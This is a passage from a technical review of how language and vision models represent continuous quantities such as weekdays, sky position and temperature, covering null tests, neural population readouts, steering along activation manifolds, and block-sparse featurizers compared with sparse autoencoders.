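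Together, the three searches for activations between the days are good evidence that the weekday circle is an arrangement of seven states. The circle is real, since the averages lie in calendar order. But the result may not generalize to every curve, because little in the text would have led the model to fill the gaps between days. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, and every excerpt ended in the name of one of the seven days. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point and leave colour, which varies continuously, for later work.

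The result also changes what counts as splitting. If the model has seven weekday states, a dictionary with one latent for each day has not split anything, although it omits the order of the days. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire found that SAEs of different designs produced different borders between the days, but the exact shape of those borders hardly matters if ordinary activations seldom fall near them.

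### The night sky

Position on the sky varies continuously in two dimensions, which makes it a better test. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) inserted the names of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". For seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, they reduced the activations at the end of the prompt to eight principal components. They then fitted a linear readout to the objects' positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position.

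In six of the models, readouts from the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance in position, with a typical error of 12° to 21°. A random guess would typically be off by 90°. A constellation usually has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the readouts often place an object in or next to the right constellation. The readout did much worse on the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, although that model located over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked for their coordinates.

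The researchers also tested two other layouts, a flat map and a true three-dimensional map. A flat map would have to split the sky along a line where one coordinate jumps from 360° back to 0°. When they compared the distances between activations with those on a sphere and on a flat map, this coordinate added nothing. A true three-dimensional map would place distant stars further from the centre, and they found no consistent sign of that.

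This is good evidence that the activations carry position on the sky in a sphere-like arrangement, but much weaker evidence that the model has a continuous map. The prompts ask which object is nearby, so two neighbouring stars will often have the same answer, and this could be enough to make their activations similar. As with the arch, smoothness can then produce the shape. The three smoothest waves on a sphere are the coordinates x, y and z, so principal component analysis will tend to return a sphere whenever similarity falls with distance across the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ask how much of their result word statistics could explain.

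The result also depends on the prompts. The researchers kept the prompts about nearby objects because these gave better results. With general prompts, such as "X was named after", the signal almost disappeared from the top eight components and was weak in the top 32. The model may therefore build the arrangement only when it needs to name a neighbour. Leaving out one object is also a fairly easy test, because the fit still includes Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula when it places Betelgeuse. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test. The researchers also didn't use persistent homology to check for the cavity that a sphere should have.

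### Curves that belong to a related quantity

Researchers can find a real curve in a model's activations but attribute it to the wrong quantity. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit may come from the model's representation of 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three models that added and multiplied two-digit numbers. They listed the related quantities in advance, removed the directions for those quantities from the activations, and fitted the shape again. They called a shape "owned" if the removal increased the evidence for it over a simple smooth trend, and "inherited" otherwise.

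Of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and processing method, 81% had an inherited shape. All 217 shapes for the answer's digits and the carries were inherited. This is partly a result of the arithmetic, because the average activation for a last digit is a mixture of the averages for the products that end in it. The 81% therefore shows how heavily related quantities overlap, not what share of the curves are false. Only 46 combinations passed all the study's tests, which also required a clear shape and an effect on the model's answer.

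The same question applies to the temperature line that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Their template changed only the number, so the line may belong to the model's representation of numbers. If sentences about 70 miles or 70 dollars produced the same line, calling it a temperature feature would be misleading.

### Null tests for a claimed curve

Shuffling the labels is the simplest control. The analyst assigns the values to the inputs at random and repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of layer and shape. Kumar and colleagues used shuffling more narrowly, to choose directions at a given layer. They shuffled the values 1,000 times and kept only directions that separated the real values more strongly than 99% of the shuffled versions did. But passing a shuffle test only shows that the activations are related to the values. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360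 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and the models use the calendar order. The weekday circle therefore passes easily, although it is not continuous.

A stricter control is to generate random activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These have the same principal components, so a shape that appears in both plots is not evidence of special structure in the real data. If the real activations form a ring of radius 1, none of them lie within half a radius of the centre, but about 22% of the random points would. Seven clusters around the ring would also leave the centre empty, so this control can rule out a featureless cloud but not a set of discrete states. When the data are averages for ordered values, the random versions should also be equally smooth along the scale, because otherwise an arch produced by smoothness alone would pass the test.

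The analyst should also plot single activations and count how many lie between the averages. This can mislead in the other direction, as with the web text about weekdays, where differences in context made the gaps look full. Where possible, the texts being compared should differ only in the value.

Leaving values out of the fit tests whether the curve predicts activations it wasn't fitted to. For temperature, one could fit the curve without any value from 60°F to 70°F and then measure how far the omitted activations lie from it. If the curve isn't clearly closer to them than a straight line between the activations for 59°F and 71°F, the data give no reason to believe that the curve bends there. The gap has to be wide because the activations on either side of a narrow gap almost determine where the omitted ones lie.

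Most of the curves in this field come from template sentences, so natural text is their hardest test. For example, an analyst can fit a temperature curve to activations from a template, then check whether activations from ordinary weather reports fall on it in the right order, including reports that give the temperature in words or in Celsius. If they don't, the curve may describe only how the model completes one kind of sentence.

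## Whether the model uses the value that can be read out

If a temperature curve still fits the model's activations on ordinary weather reports, an analyst can estimate the temperature from those activations, but the model itself may never do so. Its later layers might use the whole curve, one direction through it, a few separate stretches, or none of it. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem, because estimating a value from a population of neurons doesn't show whether or how the brain uses it.

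### Three readouts

Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced the best-known readout, the population vector, in 1986. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* sets out the steps. The experimenter first fits each cell's average firing rate with a constant plus a sine and a cosine of the target's angle. The fit gives the cell's mean rate b and its preferred direction, which can be drawn as an arrow c of length 1. At any later moment, the experimenter subtracts the mean from the cell's current rate r, multiplies the arrow by the difference, and adds up the arrows of all N cells:

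P = (r₁ − b₁)c₁ + … + (r_N − b_N)c_N

P points in the estimated direction of movement. A cell that fires below its mean contributes an arrow pointing away from its preferred direction.

The same sum works for latents. Suppose that eight latents have preferred angles every 45°, starting at 0°, and that the strength of each is max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ is its preferred angle. When θ is 60°, four of them are active:

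| Preferred angle | Strength | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.966 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 90° | 0.866 | 0 | 0.866 |
| 135° | 0.259 | −0.183 | 0.183 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | 1.732 |

An arrow with these two parts points to exactly 60°. Using only the strongest latent would give 45°, and the error can reach 22.5° at other angles. Adding the arrows gives the exact direction at every angle because the latents form four opposite pairs. At most one latent in each pair is active, and its arrow is the projection of the true direction onto the pair's axis. The four projections add up to twice the true direction.

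An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of this kind. If the eight decoder directions point at the preferred angles on a flat circle, the reconstruction points in the same direction as the population vector, though its length may differ. An analyst who looks only at the strongest latent discards the information that distinguishes 60° from 45°.

The population vector needs even coverage. Without the 90° latent, the sum in the example points to 41°. The population vector also needs each unit to have a single preferred direction. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports that most of the recorded neurons responded to two opposite directions of motion, so their arrows largely cancelled and the population vector did much worse than more complex readouts.

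Linear regression copes better with uneven coverage because it learns its weights from examples with known values. For an angle, it estimates cos θ and sin θ, which avoids the jump from 360° to 0°. With the 90° latent missing, one set of weights that it could find is

cos θ = z₀ − z₁₈₀

sin θ = √2(z₄₅ − z₂₂₅) − (z₀ − z₁₈₀)

where z₀ is the strength of the latent that prefers 0°, and so on. At 60° these give 0.5 and 0.866, which is the right angle again. The regression doesn't need to know any tuning curves. By contrast, most readouts for arm movement start from a model that predicts firing from movement and invert it, according to *Decoding arm speed during reaching*.

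Maximum likelihood uses the tuning curves together with a description of the noise. For each candidate value s, it calculates how probable the observed activity would be, and it picks the value with the highest probability. Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*, describe the usual version for neurons with Poisson noise. If neuron i has an expected count of λᵢ(s) and an observed count of nᵢ, the logarithm of the probability is, apart from a constant,

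Σ nᵢ log λᵢ(s) − Σ λᵢ(s)

When the tuning curves cover the range evenly, the second sum is almost the same for every s and can be ignored. If the curves are also Gaussian with equal heights and widths, the best estimate is the average of the cells' preferred values, weighted by each cell's spike count. For example, if cells that prefer 60°F, 70°F and 80°F fire 2, 6 and 4 spikes, the estimate is 71.7°F.

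A Bayesian readout multiplies the probability of the observed activity given each value by how common that value is, then takes either the most probable value or the probability-weighted average of all values. How common each value is matters less as the population grows. The strengths of latents vary because of context rather than random noise, so the analyst would have to measure that variation and use it in place of the Poisson formula.

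### Why more units may not help

Adding neurons improves these estimates if their noise is independent. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified a kind of shared noise that no readout can average away. It makes the neurons vary together exactly as they would if the stimulus had changed slightly. If ε is the variance of this apparent change, the population's Fisher information is

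I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

where I₀ is the information it would carry without the shared noise. However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε. Suppose that each neuron adds 0.01 per square degree to I₀ and that ε is 4 square degrees. Without the shared noise, the smallest possible standard deviation of an unbiased estimate would be 1° with 100 neurons and 0.3° with 1,000. With it, the limits are 2.2° and 2.02°, and no number of neurons can bring them below 2°.

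*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes a likely source of this noise. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its errors along with its signal. The effect is hard to see directly because correlations that don't limit information are much larger. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore examined how information grows with the number of neurons in mouse visual cortex, and found signs of a limit. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argued that only this kind of noise can impose it. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* points out that their proof covered only certain noise patterns, and proves a version for samples of different sizes from one fixed population.

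A language model adds no random noise to its activations, but its input could have the same effect. Suppose a model reads 100 random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 and estimates the mean of the distribution they came from. Their average typically misses the true mean by about 10. Even a perfect model would pass this error on to its activation, and every latent computed from that activation would share it. A thousand latents would then estimate the true mean no better than a few good ones, but they could still give a precise reading of the model's own estimate, which is the quantity the model could use.

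Context could also move an activation along its curve, as phrases such as "very rainy" slightly moved Llama's weekday activations around their circle. A readout confined to the circle can't distinguish this from a difference in the day, but one that uses other directions might, if the phrase also changes the activation in those directions. So even if adding latents stops improving an estimate, the extra latents aren't necessarily duplicates.

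### Readable information and used information

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that being able to read information from neural activity does not show that the activity represents it, mainly because researchers rarely know what information a readout has found. Experimenters often make this inference from readout to representation, which the paper calls the decoder's dictum.

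Edge orientation in the human visual cortex is a good example because researchers know how the neurons there encode it. Readouts can recover the orientation from brain scans, even though each point in a typical scan covers more than 2 mm in every dimension, which is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that share a preferred orientation. Ritchie and colleagues list three competing explanations: the scan may sample the columns unevenly, the cortex's map of the visual field may have a bias, or the edges of the picture may leave their own pattern. In each case, the readout succeeds without using the columns as the brain presumably does. Readouts of motion are even more misleading because they work better in the primary visual cortex than in area MT, although most MT cells encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion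 at all.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that represented numbers in binary. A readout based on their decimal digits still succeeded, because there is a systematic mapping between the two systems. There is also a systematic mapping between the latents and the curve they tile, so temperature could be readable from either one while the model used the other, or neither.

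To find out what a system uses, researchers have to change its activity and observe the effect. But electrical stimulation can force a group of neurons into a joint pattern that they never produce on their own, and the animal's reaction may then reveal little about normal function. In 2017 Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued that researchers interpreting such experiments should consider whether the perturbation stays within the brain's own patterns of activity. A change along the natural curve replaces one ordinary state with another, so its effect is easier to interpret.

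McKenzie (2026), in *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement*, measures how unnatural a change is by dividing it into movement along the curve, gain (a stronger or weaker version of an existing state) and movement in any other direction. On a circle around the origin, the midpoint between 0° and 90° lies at 45° and 0.71 times the radius, so by this measure it differs from an ordinary state only in gain. The midpoint between opposite points is the centre, which has no angle. Straight-line interventions are therefore much less disruptive between neighbouring values than between distant ones. McKenzie shows that one generally can't tell from the final state alone where a change started, but someone who intervenes on an AI model knows the starting point.

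### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew another curve through the model's average output probabilities. The output probabilities for weekdays form a loop because the model gives most of its probability to the right day and much of the rest to the days on either side.

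To steer the model from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two days' average activations, first using a straight line and then following the curve. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. In the demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path from Monday to Friday also produced words that are not days.

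The table gives two comparisons for each task. The first is the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve, with the activation distances measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The second is how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering, summed over the whole path, and lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight |
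|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. These scores somewhat overstate the match because they exclude any departure in directions in which the activation curve doesn't vary.

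The study is strong evidence that a single straight line is a poor way to move between distant values, but weaker evidence that the model uses a continuous curve. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday. Inserting those averages should make the model answer "Wednesday" and then "Thursday" even if the positions between them mean nothing, as experiments on Llama's seven weekday states suggest. A better test would compare the curve with straight segments joining each day's average to the next. If the segments worked as well, the curve's smooth stretches between days would have added nothing.

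Layer 28 is near the end of the model's 32 layers, so the activation there may already hold the answer rather than a value the model is still working with. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered outputs directly, and they leave steering intermediate quantities to future work.

Their experiment with a simulated car involves a truly continuous quantity. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to drive out of a valley, then moved the network's activation from one car position to another in 20 steps. When the activation followed the curve, the predicted frames showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When it followed the straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its final position.

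These frames are the best evidence in the study that intermediate points on a curve have intermediate effects. The numbers for the car are less informative. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve, but they calculated the output curve from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position, not from the predicted frames. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, so some agreement between them is guaranteed.

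In another experiment, researchers gave language models long random walks through words arranged on a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one dimension of the grid changed the model's position in that dimension and had little effect on the other. The words had no such arrangement in the training data, so the model must have built the layout from the prompt. But the 25 positions on the grid are discrete, like the seven days of the week.

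### Beliefs about a random series

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, ran the original version of the experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B estimates the mean and spread of a series of random numbers. The mean and spread vary almost continuously, and the prompt never states them. The numbers were integers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the mean changed from 300 to 700 partway through a series, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value.

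The activations traced one curve as the mean varied and another, roughly at right angles to it, as the spread varied. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict activations for combinations of mean and spread by adding positions on the two curves, but the predictions failed. Mean and spread may therefore form a single two-dimensional feature here, rather than two separate features whose contributions add.

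A set of linear readouts distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. But a readout trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked only on nearby means. Reading the whole range required a family of directions, each suited to its own part of the curve.

As in the later reproduction, moving last-layer activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 also widened the predicted spread, while moving them along the curve kept it close to 100. The family of readouts kept the spread steady at least for means between 300 and 500.

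Curvature alone doesn't explain why the straight path widened the spread. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Without the rescaling, an activation halfway between two others would get the average of their scores. These scores are log probabilities, up to a constant, and averaging the log probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and equal spreads gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. The rescaling could only make it narrower. The widening must therefore come from small differences between the model's predictions and a true normal distribution, probably in the tails.

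Steering at the last layer also can't show how the model computes with the mean, because no later layers remain to use it. The experiment shows that the curve is a useful guide for changing the output, but not whether anything inside the model uses the curve.

### A comparison that uses straight directions

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model was right for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. Its activations for these numbers lie on a curve, so one might expect the model to use that curve to compare them.

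The researchers ran the model on two prompts and copied some of its activations from one run into the other. With the numbers 3 and 10, for example, the model normally answers 10. When they successfully copied in activations from a run with 60 and 10, it answered 3, not 60. The copied activations changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, but not the number itself.

They then looked for the smallest part of the activation with this effect and traced the comparison through the model:

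1. At the first number, in layer 13, the position along one direction rises with the number, roughly as its logarithm.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this value to the second number, whose own size lies along a different direction there. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so their sum keeps both values and forms a plane.
3. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane. Some of them detect that the numbers are in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers only within such a range.
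4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine the results. Together they set the activation's position along a single direction, which signals which number is larger.

Copying only the two-dimensional plane changed the answer in 81% of 400 test cases when the first number differed between the runs, and in 95% when the second did. Copying the model's whole activation at the end of that layer changed it only slightly more often, in 82.5% and 98.5% of cases. When the researchers prevented the twelve neurons from responding to the change, copying the plane had a much smaller effect.

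Copying a single direction directly tests whether the model needs the curve. It changes one coordinate to match the new number and leaves the others unchanged, so the activation as a whole matches neither number's position on the curve. Copying the direction at the first number still changed the answer in 94% of cases.

The 94% figure needs some caution. Copying the entire activation at the same place, which includes this direction, changed the answer in only 7% of cases. Hindupur and colleagues found the direction by training it to change the answer, and they acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. A second search from a different starting point found nearly the same direction, so it isn't an accident of one run. For the second number, they used the top principal component, which requires no such training, and copying it still worked in 79% of cases.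 The 79% and the results for the plane are better evidence than the 94%.

The study refutes the general claim that a model computes with a curve whenever its activations contain one. It doesn't refute the evidence from line breaks, because the two tasks require different computations. To find the larger of two numbers, the model only has to subtract one value from the other and check the sign, which it can do with a single direction for each number. To find how many characters remain on a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku matches a character count to a line width, and a single direction would not have worked for this in its attention heads. The subtraction method also could not cover the full range of weekdays, because they lie on a circle, and values along any single direction rise and then fall around a circle. Hindupur and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that don't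 repeat.

The experiments also left out comparisons between close numbers, where a curve might help most. The two numbers in each pair used in the copying tests differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, so that the researchers could see the effect in the first digit of the answer. On a logarithmic scale, 98 and 99 are only about a tenth as far apart as 10 and 11. The model tells such numbers apart correctly, but nobody has shown that it uses the same two directions to do so. The copying tests show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the model would fail without them, since it may have other ways to reach the same result.

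### Telling use of the curve from use of the pieces

The steering experiments compared a curve with a straight line, and the comparison study did much the same. Neither tested the curve against the latents that tile it. As with the line-break interventions, moving along the curve changes both the position on the curve and the latents' activations. Separating the two descriptions requires looking at how the model's own components respond to the activation.

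If a model uses the whole curve, one operation should work for every value. The rotation in Haiku's line-break heads is the best example so far. For temperature, an analyst could look for a component that compares a temperature with a threshold mentioned earlier in the text, and fit a rotation or other matrix to it using values below 60°F. The same matrix should then predict how the component behaves at 80°F. Moving the activation from 70°F to 73°F should also change a later decision by an intermediate amount, with no jump where one latent replaces the next. Copying only one coordinate of the curve should fail or produce confused answers, while copying all of them together should work. In Qwen, copying one coordinate was usually enough, which is evidence against the use of the whole curve.

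To use the pieces separately, the model would need a nonlinear step. On a flat circle, measuring the activation along one tile's direction gives cos(θ − θᵢ), which is positive over half the circle. Responding only to a narrow stretch takes a threshold, which the model's neurons have. If the model uses the pieces, it should therefore have a set of neurons that each respond to one stretch of the range, and switching off one of them should spoil the model's answers only in that stretch. The boundaries between stretches should also stay in the same place whichever SAE the analyst trains, because they would belong to the model.

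The layer 14 neurons in Qwen are the closest known case. They respond to limited ranges of numbers, and the comparison depends on them as a group. But Hindupur and colleagues froze all twelve comparison neurons together, so their main test doesn't show whether individual neurons matter only in their own ranges. Freezing them one at a time and plotting the errors against the two numbers would show whether they do.

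## Whether the whole feature can be recovered

An SAE that spreads a continuous feature over many latents usually still contains the information needed to rebuild it. Researchers can try to identify which latents represent the same feature. They can also train a new dictionary whose units are small subspaces, so that a whole curve fits inside one unit.

### Regrouping the latents of an SAE

Comparing decoder directions is a poor way to find related latents. Two latents that together capture a circle can have perpendicular directions, but most unrelated latents in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. When twelve latents tile a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, but latents three places apart have a cosine of 0. A search could still follow the circle from neighbour to neighbour, but on a curve that bends through many dimensions, even neighbours can be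 nearly perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues instead use the record of which latents were active on which inputs. Raw counts of shared activity can also mislead. A latent that is active on almost every token coincides with everything, and temperature latents may coincide with weekday latents simply because weather forecasts mention both. To remove these effects, they fit the pairwise Ising model, which Elad Schneidman and colleagues applied in 2006 to cells in the retina. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. Each pattern of activity then has the probability

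p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

with one h for each latent and one J for each pair. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for whatever direct link remains between i and j. Suppose that latents A and C each have a coupling of 0.8 with B but none with each other, and that all the fields are zero. A and B then have a correlation of tanh 0.8, or 0.66. A and C also have a correlation, of 0.66² or 0.44, although their coupling is zero. Grouping by correlation would link A directly to C, whereas the Ising model attributes their shared activity to B.

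Latents that tile a feature with little overlap have negative couplings, so Bhalla and colleagues look for groups with strong couplings of either sign. But it is hard to show that two rare latents exclude each other. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they will coincide by chance about five times on average in 500 million tokens, and about 0.7% of such pairs will never coincide. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs, so if all its latents were this rare and unrelated, more than 3 million pairs would appear to exclude each other.

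Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while decoder similarity and the correlation of strengths did not. But a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well. The test supports grouping latents by shared activity, but it is too small to show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

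They then applied the method to a whole SAE without specifying what to look for. It found groups they already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for how much error and imprecision a scientific text attributes to a measurement. To see a group's shape, they projected the activations onto the subspace that the group's decoder directions span. This showed the curves for days and colours more faithfully than plotting the latents' strengths.

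The researchers call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable" and describe it as a workaround. A latent that responds to several quantities links groups that should be separate, and no grouping can repair a curve that the SAE tiled badly. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report little success with several regrouping methods on vision models, including one like the Ising method.

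### Dictionaries of subspaces

A block-sparse featurizer has the same basic layout as an SAE, but its unit is a block of b directions, typically two to four. Its reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b numbers. For each activation, the featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ and sets all the others to zero. Within an active block, the numbers can take any size and sign. On a circle of radius 1, a block with two perpendicular directions has the numbers (cos θ, sin θ), and its norm is 1 at every angle. The norm shows that the feature is present, and the two numbers give the position on it.

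Selecting by norm also makes the choice of axes inside a block arbitrary. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the norm or the reconstruction, so a single coordinate has no meaning on its own. Researchers usually plot the coordinates along their principal components.

Fel and colleagues derive this design from assumptions about how activations arise. Suppose that each block is independently active with probability p, that an active block's numbers are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the activation includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable numbers for an activation x then minimize

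½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

λ = σ² ln[(1 − p)V/p]

For example, if p is 0.01 and the ball's radius is 2, the penalty for switching on a single direction is 5.98σ², and the penalty for a two-dimensional block is 7.13σ². Representing a point on a circle with one block therefore adds a smaller penalty than using two separate directions, which adds 11.96σ². However, the ball is solid, so the derivation describes a filled disc rather than a circle. Training is meant to find the plane that contains the circle, and the block's numbers must then be plotted to see the circle itself.

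Neuroscientists have long used a similar idea to explain the visual cortex. Simple cells there respond to an edge at a precise position, while complex cells respond to an edge anywhere within a small area. The 1985 energy model treats a complex cell's response as the sum of the squared responses of several filters with the same orientation. If two filters respond with cos φ and sin φ as the edge moves, their squares add up to 1 wherever the edge is. In 2000 Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer learned such groups of filters from natural images using independent subspace analysis, and the groups behaved like complex cells. Fel and colleagues point out that a complex cell's response is like a block's norm. A block-sparse featurizer also keeps the position, which the complex cell discards.

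### The toy test

In Fel and colleagues' toy test, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of a feature's variance, while SAE latents recovered only 53%. The test used artificial activations built from 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were line segments and half were curved shapes, and each activation was the sum of points from four of them. The researchers scored the SAE using only as many latents as the feature's embedding dimension. The 53% shows that the SAE didn't capture the features compactly, but it doesn't show that the SAE lost the rest of the information.

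The data match the method's assumptions and contain no noise. Fel and colleagues also reported the best settings from a search, and in one case these allowed exactly four active blocks, the true number of features.

Two other methods that use more than one direction per unit did worse on this data, and Fel and colleagues improved both. SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, divides its code into groups called experts and compresses each to a few numbers. It recovered 71% of the variance, which rose to 85% when Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and chose the strongest experts separately for each activation.

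The other method is a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre μ and a matrix W of a few directions, and describes an activation in a region as

x = μ + Wz + noise

MFA averages the regions' reconstructions, weighting each by the probability that the activation belongs to that region. It recovered only 38% in the toy test. If an activation is the sum of a temperature and a weekday, and MFA assigns the two regions equal probability, it returns the point halfway between them instead of their sum. Adding the regions' contributions, which Fel and colleagues call a heuristic, raised the score to 88%, but it contradicts MFA's assumption that each activation comes from one region.

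### How many dimensions a block uses

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error can't determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. These bits encode which blocks are active, the values within them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in encoding what is active. Specifying which 64 of 16,384 single directions are active takes about 600 bits, while specifying 16 of 4,096 blocks of four takes about 148.

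They trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and required the reconstruction to explain 80% of the variance. At that accuracy, the model's activations could still be used to classify images. In the variant where the directions in a block must be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In the simplest variant, the best size was one to three, so single directions were best in some settings. The researchers note that description length changes little around the best block size. The bit count also treats all combinations of latents as equally likely, although latents that tile a curve are active in predictable combinations. A code that used this predictability would reduce the SAE's disadvantage.

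The estimate that features in DINOv3 have about three dimensions comes from the stable rank. This is the total variance of a block's numbers divided by the variance along their strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions. It averaged two to four, even for blocks with up to 16 dimensions. The effective rank, another measure in the same study, was about ten for 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three variants. The estimate of three therefore describes how concentrated the variance is, and capturing the whole feature may take many more dimensions.

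Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D objects with the sun in different positions, and found a block whose norm followed the amount of light on the object, whatever the object was. This is good evidence that a block can track a physical quantity in a real model. But the block represents brightness by its norm, and a single SAE latent could do the same with its activation strength.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

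Each curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 covers a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE latent that fills a gap between those neurons, but a single block of 16 directions from Fel and colleagues' method covers all orientations. The researchers tested the block on artificial curves at every orientation from 0° to 360°.

As the curve turned, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic, which repeats once, accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second accounts for 18% and gives the same value for two curves 180° apart. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120°. Earlier researchers had noticed that some of the model's curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations, and Fel and colleagues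 explain this as a response to the second harmonic.

Any loop is a sum of harmonics, so the researchers checked that the ones they found weren't a by-product of noise. They gave the same block an input with only the first harmonic, plus noise as strong as everything they had removed. The second and third harmonics then each made up about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real data.

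This rules out noise, but the neurons' bell-shaped tuning remains a simpler explanation. Evenly spaced Gaussian tuning curves with a width of 24° would give a second harmonic with 59% of the first one's variance and a third with 25%. The figures are 59% and 39% in the model's response before the featurizer. Much of the new structure could therefore be the old tuning curves described as waves, although the block still shows that all these detectors respond to the same quantity.

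This feature needs six dimensions to hold all three harmonics, but its stable rank is about 3.4 if the first harmonic's variance is spread evenly over its plane.

### Blocks that split or join features

Jerpelea and Ananthram, who were not involved in developing the method, tested it on similar artificial data with blocks of three directions. They compared it to an SAE, with and without regrouping. Features occurred independently in one version of the data, and some tended to occur together in the other. The table shows the share of a feature's variance that each method recovered.

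| Method | Independent features | Features that occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 36% | 36% |
| SAE, regrouped with ValuePCA | 60% | 41% |
| SAE, regrouped by partial correlation | 65% | 59% |
| Blocks | 77% | 77% |

Like Ising couplings, partial correlation discounts indirect links. This may be why it held up better when features occurred together. The blocks did even better, but still fell well short of the 93% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported.

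This happened mainly because many features were split between two blocks. Early in training, two blocks began to learn the same feature, then diverged until each covered different directions of it. Which features split depended on the random seed, and every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs. When the researchers let eight blocks be active instead of four, every feature split. They reduced the splitting by preventing blocks with overlapping directions from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90% on the harder data.

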